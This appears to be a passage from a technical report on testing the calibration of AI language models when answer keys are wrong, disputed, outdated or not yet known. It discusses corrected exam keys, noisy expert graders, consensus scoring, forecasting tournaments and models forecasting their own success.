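Errors in the answer key make a model appear most overconfident on its most reliable answers. They distort the logarithmic score most, since a single wrong key makes it infinite if the model gives 100% confidence to the right answer.

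These figures assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the key's. If both sets of errors come from the same bad source, the result is distorted in the opposite direction. In the extreme case, the model is wrong only on the fifth of the questions that the key gets wrong, and it gives the same wrong answers. Its measured accuracy is then 100%, and it looks underconfident by 20 points. This is a particular risk in fields with few published sources, where the author of the key and the model may both have relied on the only published figure.

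Tests that keep only hard questions also tend to keep questions with wrong answer keys. SimpleQA, for example, kept a question only if at least one trial answer was marked wrong. A question with a wrong key nearly always passes a filter like this, because correct answers don't match the key and are marked wrong.

### Correcting Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues checked the exam in two stages. First, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers weighed the evidence. 668 questions passed this stage unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs that kept each question's original purpose, and a final reviewer chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because settling them would require unusual assumptions,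 an outside authority, expertise the team lacked or the resolution of a dispute between experts.

Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation, so they don't show that nearly half of the answers were wrong. The scores suggest that Zhai and colleagues changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the text-only items, which they used to compare models. Most faulty answers were incorrect, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Incorrect answers made up 71% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

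Among the questions that failed the first stage, the reviewers judged 37% of mathematics answers wrong and left few undecided, but in physics, engineering and the humanities they left about two thirds to three quarters undecided. This difference is partly due to the procedure, which put questions in the uncertain group if their field had no firm way of checking answers.

The corrections raised accuracy and lowered calibration error for all seven models in the results table. Calibration error here is a smoothed root-mean-square measure, in percentage points. The revised subset contains only items whose question or answer changed.

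| | Accuracy, full set | Calibration error, full set | Accuracy, revised subset | Calibration error, revised subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |

Errors in the exam therefore explained part of the apparent overconfidence, but most of it remained. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error on the full set fell by only an eighth. Its average confidence barely moved, and calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, so the improvement came almost entirely from higher accuracy. Some of the remaining error may also come from faulty questions, since the full set appears to include the uncertain ones.

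The new key may favor the models somewhat. Grok 4.1 got 43% of the revised questions right but only about 24% of the others (calculated from the published figures). Failures by several strong models could prompt another expert review, and models also suggested repairs, so the reviewers were more likely to find a key's mistakes where the models disagreed with it. The revised questions may also be easier.

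Low confidence was a weak sign that a question was faulty. Average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after errors in a question's wording were fixed, which is too small a change to identify individual faulty questions.

Audits of the exam's physics questions found very different error rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 of 202 text-only questions on which the grader had rejected a model's answers. It attributed 86 of these rejections to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Without the 86 questions, the average accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. The 79% is probably too high, because an audit of rejected answers can't find questions where the model's answer matches an incorrect reference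 answer. The two audits selected different questions, so neither error rate applies to the whole exam.

Some evaluations now use later versions instead of the original. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge, for its Intelligence Index. But verification doesn't remove every fault. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) drew questions from both the original exam and HLE-Verified for a new mathematics benchmark, and its experts still had to remove faulty items, including some with wrong reference answers.

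A full review is expensive, so testers often check only suspicious questions. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Islamic scholarship, used a trial run to pick out 462 questions for reasons such as sharp disagreement between two automatic graders. Experts then corrected 112 of them, or 3.2% of the whole test. Another method is to look for answers that many models share. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the models' shared answer was right in 61 resolved cases.

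Both methods give only a lower bound on the number of errors, because nobody reviews the questions that look normal. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence in a field with few written sources than on MMLU, whose subjects many textbooks cover.

### Several unreliable graders

If nobody has a reliable key, the tester can ask several experts to mark each of the model's answers right or wrong. Their marks will contain errors, and collecting more answers doesn't make those errors cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows how to correct for them. Let a be the chance that an expert marks a wrong answer as right, and b the chance that the expert marks a right answer as right. Among answers with the same confidence,

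share marked right = a + (b − a) × accuracy

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and an expert marks 80% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones as right. The expert then marks 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66% of all answers as right, so a calibrated model looks 14 points overconfident. Having the expert mark more answers does not remove this bias. If three such experts err independently, their majority vote marks 90% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones as right. This raises the measured accuracy to 72%, which is still 8 points too low.

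A tester who knows a and b can solve the equation for accuracy: (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.8. If the error rates are unknown, the tester can estimate them from the pattern of agreement among three or more experts, provided the experts err independently and the tester knows that at least one of them does better than chance. Two experts are enough if the tester can also split the answers into two groups with different accuracy, such as those given with low and high confidence. One expert is generally not enough, because a low share of "right" marks could come from either a poor model or a harsh grader.

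The same bias makes it risky to adjust a model's confidence toward expert agreement. In the example, a developer who saw that experts approved 66% of the answers would lower the model's confidence from 80% to 66%. Its confidence would then match the experts' approval rate but be 14 points below its actual accuracy.

In experiments with ordinary classifiers on four datasets covering income, credit defaults, mortgages and medical spending, researchers took the original labels as the truth and simulated two to four annotators who sometimes got them wrong. They then recalibrated the classifiers with three methods, using each method once with the average annotation and once with the corrected one. Measured against the original labels, the average annotation increased the calibration error in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method, and the corrected annotation reduced it in 11. On the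 income data, the error was 0.066 before recalibration. A method that replaces each probability with the average annotation for its bin raised it to 0.092, while the same method with corrected annotations lowered it to 0.008.

In a test with real people's labels for photographs of animals and vehicles, fitting to the average label made calibration look better when scored against the same kind of label, but made it worse when scored against the reference labels. A developer without reference labels would have seen only the improvement.

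The experiments used two-category classifiers, not language models, but marking an answer right or wrong is also a two-way choice. The method's assumptions are a bigger obstacle. It requires each expert's error rates to be the same whatever the model's confidence. In a specialist field, questions that are hard for the model are often hard for the experts too, so experts probably make more mistakes where the model's confidence is low. Experts who trained on the same textbook may also share its errors, which the method would then treat as the truth.

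### Scoring against a spread of opinion

Sometimes the experts' answers differ because the question is open. Suppose 70% of experts accept a claim and 30% reject it. The tester can score the model's stated probability p against each expert's answer in turn, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. The average Brier score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The best report is 0.7, which gives the lowest possible average score, 0.21. Reporting certainty that the claim is true averages 0.30, and reporting 0.5 averages 0.25. The tester can subtract the 0.21, which comes from the experts' disagreement, and compare models on the remaining (p − 0.7)², where p is the model's report. Estimating the split requires a reasonable number of experts. If 70% of a profession accept a claim, the share among ten randomly chosen members has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

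A score of this kind measures how well the model predicts expert opinion, not how well it estimates the probability that the claim is true. Suppose ten experts judge independently, each is right 70% of the time, and the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand. If they split seven to three, the majority is about 97% likely to be right. But if all ten rely on the same study, their agreement adds almost nothing to what that study shows. The prompt should therefore specify whether the model is to estimate the share of experts who would accept the claim or the probability that the claim is true.

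### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading academic economists. The data contain 45,983 answers from 179 economists to 885 propositions about subjects such as trade, taxes and financial regulation, published from 2011 to 2026. The economists choose from five main options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Gürdal and Torul told each model to answer as an expert academic economist and to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the economists' most common answer, and treated a rating of 7 as 70% confidence.

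The last column of the table gives the uncertainty term, calculated from the published accuracy. This is the Brier score a model would get if its confidence on every question equaled its overall accuracy.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 64% | 0.061 | 0.238 | 0.231 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 59% | 0.101 | 0.247 | 0.242 |
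| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 85% | 65% | 0.206 | 0.270 | 0.229 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 45% | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.248 |
| Economists | 58% | 52% | 0.218 | 0.321 | 0.249 |

All 15 models were overconfident on average, and each would have had a better Brier score if it had given the same confidence for every answer. Their confidence was only slightly higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones, by at most 0.57 points on a ten-point scale.

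Models did worse when the economists disagreed. They also matched the panel less often on recent questions, but this decline shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant once Gürdal and Torul accounted for disagreement and uncertainty among the economists. In some of the most contested groups of questions, accuracy fell below 40% while confidence stayed high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly lowered its confidence on divisive questions, whereas Grok 4.1 hardly did.

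Some of this apparent overconfidence comes from the grading. The economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time, but the models chose it only 0.1% of the time. A model that answered "agree" when most economists strongly agreed was marked wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the most common answer 59% of the time but was within one step of it 97% of the time. If answers within one step counted as correct, its average confidence of 65% would make it badly underconfident. That standard is too generous, since it accepts "uncertain" in place of "agree", but whether the model looks overconfident clearly depends on how close an answer must be to count as correct.

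The comparison with people is even less reliable. Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower ECE than the economists, but the economists were rating confidence in their own opinions, not predicting the most common vote. An economist who is sure of a minority view therefore counts as confidently wrong, even if the view is correct. Gürdal and Torul found that the most confident economists matched the majority less often than moderately confident ones, and suggest that many of the most confident hold minority positions.

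There is a reasonable case for treating consensus as the truth. Many questions of economic policy will not be settled by experiment, and a group of specialists has usually considered more evidence than any one member. On most questions, someone with no training in economics who has to act on a model's answer would do better if the model gave the view of most economists than if it departed from that view without explanation. A test that did not use consensus would also have to leave out contested questions, so it could not measure how the model behaves on them.

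The objection to a consensus key is that it rewards repeating the literature, including its mistakes, and marks a model wrong for being right before the profession is. The faulty keys in Humanity's Last Exam also came from experts. Gürdal and Torul warn that their measure mixes agreement with the dominant view and correctness, especially when the most common answer has only about 40% of the votes. In a vote that close, a few economists could change the key by changing their minds. The choice of panel also matters, since all 15 models matched the American panel more often than the European one.

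A tester can avoid much of this dispute by claiming only to measure whether a model knows what economists think, because consensus is a doubtful key for whether a proposition is true. A test of opinion should score the model against the full distribution of votes. Suppose 40% of economists agree with a proposition, 35% are uncertain and 25% disagree. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 40% has correctly described how many of them agree. If the key accepted only the most common answer, the model would be marked right on every question of this kind with only 40% confidence, so it would look underconfident by 60 percentage points.

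Asking more models is a poor substitute for asking more experts. Pairs of models gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with 39% for pairs of economists. On the most contested third of the questions, the figures were 61% and 31%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company, so a panel of 15 models provides far fewer than 15 independent opinions.

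### Checking whether answers fit together

Some tests need no answer key because they compare a model's answers with each other. If a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its negation 60%, the two sum to 130% instead of 100%. At least one is therefore wrong, and the two errors total at least 30 points, whatever the truth is. Summing the probabilities of competing answers and comparing a hard question with an easier one it contains, both described earlier, work the same way.

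Another test uses the product rule. The probability of answering a two-step question correctly should equal the probability of getting the first step right, times the probability of getting the second right given the first. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, confidence in the whole answer should be 0.4. Matta and colleagues measured the average departure from this rule on two-step questions as 0.06 for stated confidence and 0.26 for sampling agreement. Here too, stated confidence did better only because it was almost always near 1. (Their version supplied the known answer to the first step, so it needed part of a key.)

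Rewording a question can also test whether a model's confidence and answers are stable. Matta and colleagues asked for each of 1,500 facts in two phrasings, and confidence, measured by agreement among sampled answers, changed by 0.16 on average. The AA-Symmetry test in Artificial Analysis's Decision Index checks whether a model's decision stays consistent when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated.

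A consistently wrong model can pass all of these coherence tests. If a model has learned that the heating value of coke is 28.0, it can assign that figure 90% confidence in every phrasing of the question and split the other 10% among the alternatives. Its probabilities sum to 1, and it rejects the right answer, 24.8, every time. Failing a coherence test shows that some of a model's confidences are wrong, but passing is little evidence that they are right.

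### Comparison with a better-calibrated model

A second model can be used in place of an answer key if its confidence is trustworthy, even if it is weaker than the model being tested. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that forecast whether investments will double in value. The stronger model assigns a probability of 10% to half of the cases and 70% to the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker model always assigns 50% and is known to be calibrated, so half of the investments must double. The stronger model's probabilities are therefore too low on average.

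The correction makes the smallest change that removes the conflict. Under the Brier score, this raises both probabilities by 10 points, from 10% and 70% to 20% and 80%. Because the average forecast was 0.1 too low, the change reduces the Brier score by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.01, regardless of which investments double.

Kong and colleagues prove that a correction with guaranteed improvement exists if and only if no possible set of outcomes would make both models calibrated. The method doesn't need the correct answers, but it needs many questions because it relies on how the two models' predictions vary together.

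The researchers tested the method on three families of models with about 8 billion parameters each. The weaker model in each pair was the base model, and the stronger one was the version trained to follow instructions, which was more accurate in most cases but also more overconfident.

| ECE of the instruction-trained model | MMLU-Redux, before → after | CommonsenseQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
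| Qwen3-8B | 0.127 → 0.035 | 0.136 → 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.253 → 0.134 | 0.210 → 0.105 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.166 → 0.022 | 0.169 → 0.057 |

Accuracy stayed almost the same, and the Brier score improved in all six cases. Temperature scaling, a standard correction fitted to known answers, did much better for Llama, with an ECE of 0.036 on MMLU-Redux. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, and Kong and colleagues say the method may take too much computation for open-ended answers.

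The main difficulty in a specialist field is finding a calibrated reference. A base model that is calibrated on exam subjects may not be calibrated on undocumented ones, and users of a closed model usually can't get its base version. Kong and colleagues suggest checking the reference against a small set of questions with known answers, but finding these seed questions is again a problem.

A badly wrong model can pass even when the reference is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the reference gives every case 50%, while the stronger model gives half of the cases 20% and the other half 80%, but the true rates are the reverse of the model's. The model's average is also 50%, so the method finds no conflict and changes nothing. A reference that distinguished between the two groups would expose the error.

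### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Economists have designed ways to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the organizer scores each person's answer by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose two engineers each test a chip for a feature. From earlier chips, the organizer knows that when one engineer finds the feature, the other reports it 80% of the time, and when one doesn't, the other reports it 30% of the time. If an engineer reports the feature, the organizer treats that as a forecast of an 80% chance that the other will report it too. If the engineer reports no feature, the forecast is 30%. The organizer then grades the forecast with the Brier score.

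An engineer who found the feature, and expects the other to report honestly, does better by saying so. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for "yes" and 0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.41 for "no". But if both engineers always say yes without testing anything, each scores 0.2² = 0.04, which is better than the 0.16 expected from honest reporting. Two language models that have learned the same mistake could also get excellent scores without colluding, because they would predict each other's answers very well.

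The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organizer to know such rates in advance. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

ln(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

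A standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. Suppose 35% say no and the mean prediction for "no" was 25%. The score for "no" is then ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34. If 65% say yes and the mean prediction was 72%, the score for "yes" is ln(0.65/0.72) = −0.10. The minority's answer scores higher because it is more common than people predicted.

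In theory, members of a group score best under the truth serum by answering honestly if everyone else is honest, the group is large and its members start from the same background beliefs. A panel of language models fits these conditions poorly, because there are few independent models and their errors overlap. The method also needs some members who know the right answer. If every model on the panel has learned 28.0 for coke and predicts that all the others will answer 28.0, the actual and predicted shares for that answer are both 100%. Each model then scores ln 1 = 0 for its answer and has made a perfect prediction, so the scores don't reveal the mistake.

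## When the answer changes or is not yet known

A correct answer key can be out of date a year later. A fact has expired if it was true when people wrote the model's training text but no longer is, such as a sales tax rate that has since changed. Other facts, such as the winner of a recent election, are newer than the training text, so the model could not have learned them from it. Some questions, such as whether an open mathematical conjecture is true, have no known answer.

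If a fact may be out of date, the model should give the answer it learned, but with less confidence. If the fact is newer than its training, it should say that its information ends too early, or make a forecast. If the question is open, it should say that nobody has settled it and give a probability if the user wants one. These categories can also shift, because "nobody knows" stops being true once somebody finds the answer.

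### Dated answer keys

A dated answer key lists when each answer became correct and, if it no longer is, when it stopped being correct. The question then names a date. Suppose a country raised its sales tax from 19% to 20% in April 2025, and a model's training text ends in December 2024.

| Date in the question | Right answer | Likely cause if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 19% | It never learned the rate |
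| June 2026 | 20% | Its knowledge has expired |

A key without dates can't separate these two failures, and it also penalizes newer models. If the key dates from 2024 and lists 19%, a model trained in 2026 that answers 20% with high confidence looks confidently wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used tests of factual accuracy and found that a considerable portion of their items were out of date. It tested a limited set of models, mostly open ones, so it can't show how much outdated items lower the scores of the strongest models.

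Some items need to specify the edition of a reference list as well as a date. Ornithologists regularly split one bird species into two or merge two into one, and the main checklists don't all adopt a change at the same time. The number of species in a genus therefore depends on which list the question refers to.

### How fast confidence should fall

Suppose a tenth of the facts in a field change each year, and a model was right to be 90% sure of its answers two years ago. After two years, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the facts still hold. If the changes are unrelated to the model's original errors, the chance that an answer is right today is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 73%. In general,

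confidence now = c × (1 − r)^t

where c is the confidence that was right at the time, r is the share of facts that change each year and t is the number of years since. After five years, the figure in this example would be 53%.

A model that still gives 90% confidence after two years is overconfident by 17 percentage points because it doesn't adjust for the age of its knowledge. It would be perfectly calibrated on questions about the earlier date. A tester with an answer key that records dates can ask about both dates to see whether the model misjudges what it learned or only fails to allow for the time since. The prompt has to include today's date, because otherwise the model may be unable to tell whether two months or two years have passed.

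Lowering every confidence by the same factor can make average confidence match average accuracy, but it ignores differences in how quickly facts change. Suppose a model's answers were 90% likely to be right at first, half of the facts never change, and a fifth of the other half change each year. After two years, its answers are still 90% likely to be right on the permanent facts but only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 58% likely on the others. Stating 74% for everything gives a Brier score of 0.19, while stating 90% and 58% improves it to 0.17. The model therefore needs to distinguish, at least roughly, between facts that last and facts that change. The tester can estimate the rate of change by comparing two editions of a handbook and counting the entries that differ.

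### Questions that resolve after training

If a question's answer doesn't exist until after a model's training ends, the model can't have memorized it. The tester collects forecasts and grades them after the events happen. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 KalshiBench questions, which come from Kalshi, a regulated exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. All the questions resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. The models were right 64% to 69% of the time, but their average confidence was 74% to 82%.

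Of the five models, only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast. About 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so answering 40% every time gives a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Claude scored 0.227, and the other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433. Even Claude was wrong on 21% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence.

The worst figure in the study, a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, is probably too high. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. If it had answered "yes" to all the other questions, it would have been right about 40% of the time instead of 65%. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". If so, its average confidence was 80% and it was overconfident by about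 15 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's figures show signs of the same confusion. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse relies heavily on GPT-5.2, so it has little support.

Training cutoffs are also a less certain safeguard than they seem when a question is about a published result rather than an event. *TCSAlgBench*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), asks models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. The researchers compared theorems from papers posted before and after each model's assumed cutoff and found that models did not consistently do better on the older ones. They warn that dates alone can't establish that a model hasn't seen the material, and the older and newer theorems may differ in difficulty.

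### The standing in late 2026

KalshiBench is now an early result. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. If an event happens, the bots' score against the professionals on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. A gap of 20 points means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, while a gap of 0.26 points means that they gave it 99.7% as much.

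The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove the teams are equally good. Metaculus made the same point about its spring tournament, where the 95% interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Professionals also took the top four places in the summer ranking of individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the general picture with a separate test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

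The Metaculus scores measure whole systems, which may do much better than a bare model asked for a probability. Even Metaculus's own basic bots search the news, forecast each question five times and combine the results. The winning bot in spring used several research services and repeated runs. Pooling more bots doesn't guarantee a good result. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. FutureSearch, which evaluates models on forecasting, notes that a model trained closer to the events has more of the recent news in its training data, so a gap between two models may partly reflect their training dates.

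### Whether skill at public events carries over

Good forecasts of public events show that an AI system can weigh evidence and judge its own uncertainty when it can't recall an answer. Narrow technical fields require the same skills, but the evidence available is very different. Typical Metaculus questions are about how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or what gasoline will cost in April. Past figures and news coverage exist for both, whereas a search for an unpublished property of a material may find nothing.

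A model can also score better on public questions by habitually favoring the status quo. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", and Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly. This helps in predicting whether a company will file for a stock listing by March, but not in estimating a fixed quantity that nobody has measured, since there is no status quo to start from.

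KalshiBench results suggest differences between subjects, but the samples are too small to measure them. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 79% of 47 entertainment questions and 36% of 11 cryptocurrency questions. The cryptocurrency figure has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Tournament results are therefore weak evidence about calibration in a technical field. As with seed questions, the best test is a forecast in the same subject, such as the heating value that a laboratory will report next month for a new fuel sample.

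Unpublished work is another source of questions. For First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), mathematicians submitted research problems they had solved but not made public, so no model could have read the answers. The organizers gave ten of these problems to five AI systems in October 2026, and about 30 referees graded correctness, exposition and attribution. Researchers running a similar exercise could ask each system for a probability of success before it starts, although ten problems would be far too few to measure calibration.

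### Forecasting its own success on open conjectures

A model can also forecast whether it will find the answer to an open question. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested this in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it considered open and gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving each one. Half were little known and half were moderately well known. The same model family worked on all of them through September 1, with access to web search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

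The researchers removed 13 conjectures from the main analysis. Eight were already solved when the model made its forecasts, and it had wrongly described five of these as open. Three were not clear true-or-false questions. The model had answered the other two correctly as written, but only because the wording left out conditions the original authors intended.

The model solved nine of the remaining 87 conjectures, or 10.3%, against a mean forecast of 61.7%. The proof checker Lean verified all nine proofs, although several assume some geometric facts because Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet contain them. People solved three more of the conjectures after the forecasts, and these count as failures for the model.

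| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would score. By the decomposition described earlier, about 0.27 of the 0.351 is miscalibration. But the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts, was 0.714, so the model tended to give higher forecasts to the conjectures it went on to solve. It solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%), so someone with time for only 17 could have used the forecasts to choose which to try.

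The order was useful but not very informative. If an analyst replaced every forecast with the share actually solved in its row of the table, the Brier score would fall to 0.083. Stating 10.3% every time scores 0.093, so even with this correction, which uses the outcomes themselves, the forecasts improve on a constant forecast by only about 11%.

Nine successes are also too few to measure ranking well. The standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.10 even if the successes were independent, but they aren't. One argument solved two of the conjectures and another solved three, so the nine successes represent about six separate ideas. All but one came from the little-known half of the list. The one success among the better-known conjectures had a forecast of 50%, the lowest the model could give.

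Unequal effort may also have helped the ranking. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how much work went into each conjecture. If the model worked longer on those it thought promising, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling. The researchers concede that the study therefore doesn't establish that following the forecasts would save computing time. The forecasts also weren't tied to a fixed amount of work. The paper describes one or two focused sessions per conjecture, but the original list assumed several weeks of work.

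The size of the overconfidence is also specific to this list. The model chose conjectures on which it was optimistic, so it probably picked many for which its optimism was mistaken. This selection wouldn't affect a calibrated forecaster, whose 60% forecasts would come true 60% of the time however the conjectures were chosen. For a miscalibrated model like this one, the gap of 51 points may be larger than it would be on conjectures somebody else chose. The data include no forecasts below 50%, so the study can't show whether the model recognizes problems that are clearly beyond it. And a result for one model in one branch of mathematics is weak evidence about chemistry or engineering, where an experiment can fail even when the reasoning behind it is sound.

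### Self-forecasts on code and on published theorems

Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. They asked models from 2025 and earlier to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

In a second experiment, the models decided whether to accept each of nine programming contracts in turn, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. The models saw the results of earlier contracts before deciding on the next. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a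 profit, although it did not get better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of their chances of success, so the poor results came mainly from estimates that were too high.

Working on a task doesn't necessarily improve a model's forecast of its own success. On 500 longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. One possible explanation comes from the conjecture study, where the model repeatedly mistook a plausible simplification of a problem for a nearly finished proof. For instance, it reduced the conjecture with the 90% forecast to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

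Models looked much better calibrated on the theorems of *TCSAlgBench*. They stated their confidence while writing each proof, and other AI models judged whether the proof was acceptable. The table gives root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points.

| Model and reasoning effort | Proofs accepted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.1% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 15.6% | 4.3 |
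| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 18.1% | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 10.8% | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 2.3% | 2.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the same family as the model in the conjecture study and had a similarly low success rate, but its error was 4 to 12 points instead of 51. Several differences could explain the smaller error. GPT-5.6 Sol had a proof available when it stated its confidence, it didn't choose the theorems, and it could state any probability from 0 to 1. Every theorem also had a published proof, whereas an open conjecture may be beyond any current method. The two studies can't show which of these differences matters most. A direct test would be to collect forecasts before and after each attempt on the same problems.

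Claude Opus 4.8 may have had a low error only because it stated about 2% for everything. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the low error as evidence of self-knowledge, and they report no AUROC or Brier score that would settle the question.

### Retesting each version

A calibration result is specific to the model version, prompt, settings and date of the test. In the table above, changing only the reasoning effort moved GPT-5.6 Sol's error from 4.3 to 11.7 points. The bots' deficit on Metaculus shrank from 20 points to about 1 in under a year, so anyone relying on the 2025 result in spring 2026 would have badly underrated the bots.

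A new version of a model can change the result without being any better at judging its own ability. The forecasts for the 87 conjectures add up to about 54 expected successes. If a later model stated the same probabilities and solved 54, its average confidence would match its success rate only because it was better at mathematics. A correction fitted to one version can also make the next version's forecasts less accurate. A user who had learned to treat the older model's 80% as 38% would be far too cautious about the later model's answers.

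A test record should give the prompt, the settings, the exact model version, any search tools, the date of the test and the date that the questions refer to. When a new version comes out, the tester should run the old questions on both versions so that differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison. If each version instead answered a separate set of 100 questions, with accuracy near 80%, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, which could hide a real change of 5 points.

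The old questions lose value once they or their answers become public, because the next version of the model may have trained on them. A tester can keep some questions private and add new ones for each round. Yang and colleagues designed their process to produce new theorems from each new set of papers. In a field that publishes little, new questions may arrive more slowly than new models, so the tester may need to hold back some measurements for future versions.

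## A worked test: undocumented hardware

Answer keys for questions about the inner workings of computer chips have all three problems. Makers publish little about them, outside investigators reach different results, and a new chip or software update can make a correct answer outdated. But anyone who owns a chip can run experiments on it to find answers that aren't documented.

Documentation is scarce even for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (Huerta, Abaie Shoushtary et al., 2025) notes that academic studies still use a design from 2006 as their baseline. Apple publishes even less about the Neural Engine, the part of its chips that speeds up neural networks. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) reports that the engine has no public instruction set and that a program has no documented way to confirm that a computation ran on it.

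### How a microbenchmark creates an answer

A microbenchmark is a small program that reveals a property of hardware by timing or probing it. Huerta and colleagues used one to study registers, the fast storage slots inside a processor core. Their program reads the clock, runs two multiply-and-add instructions, and reads the clock again. They changed only two of the registers that the second instruction reads.

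| The two registers | Example | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Both odd | 19 and 21 | 5 |
| One even, one odd | 18 and 21 | 6 |
| Both even | 18 and 20 | 7 |

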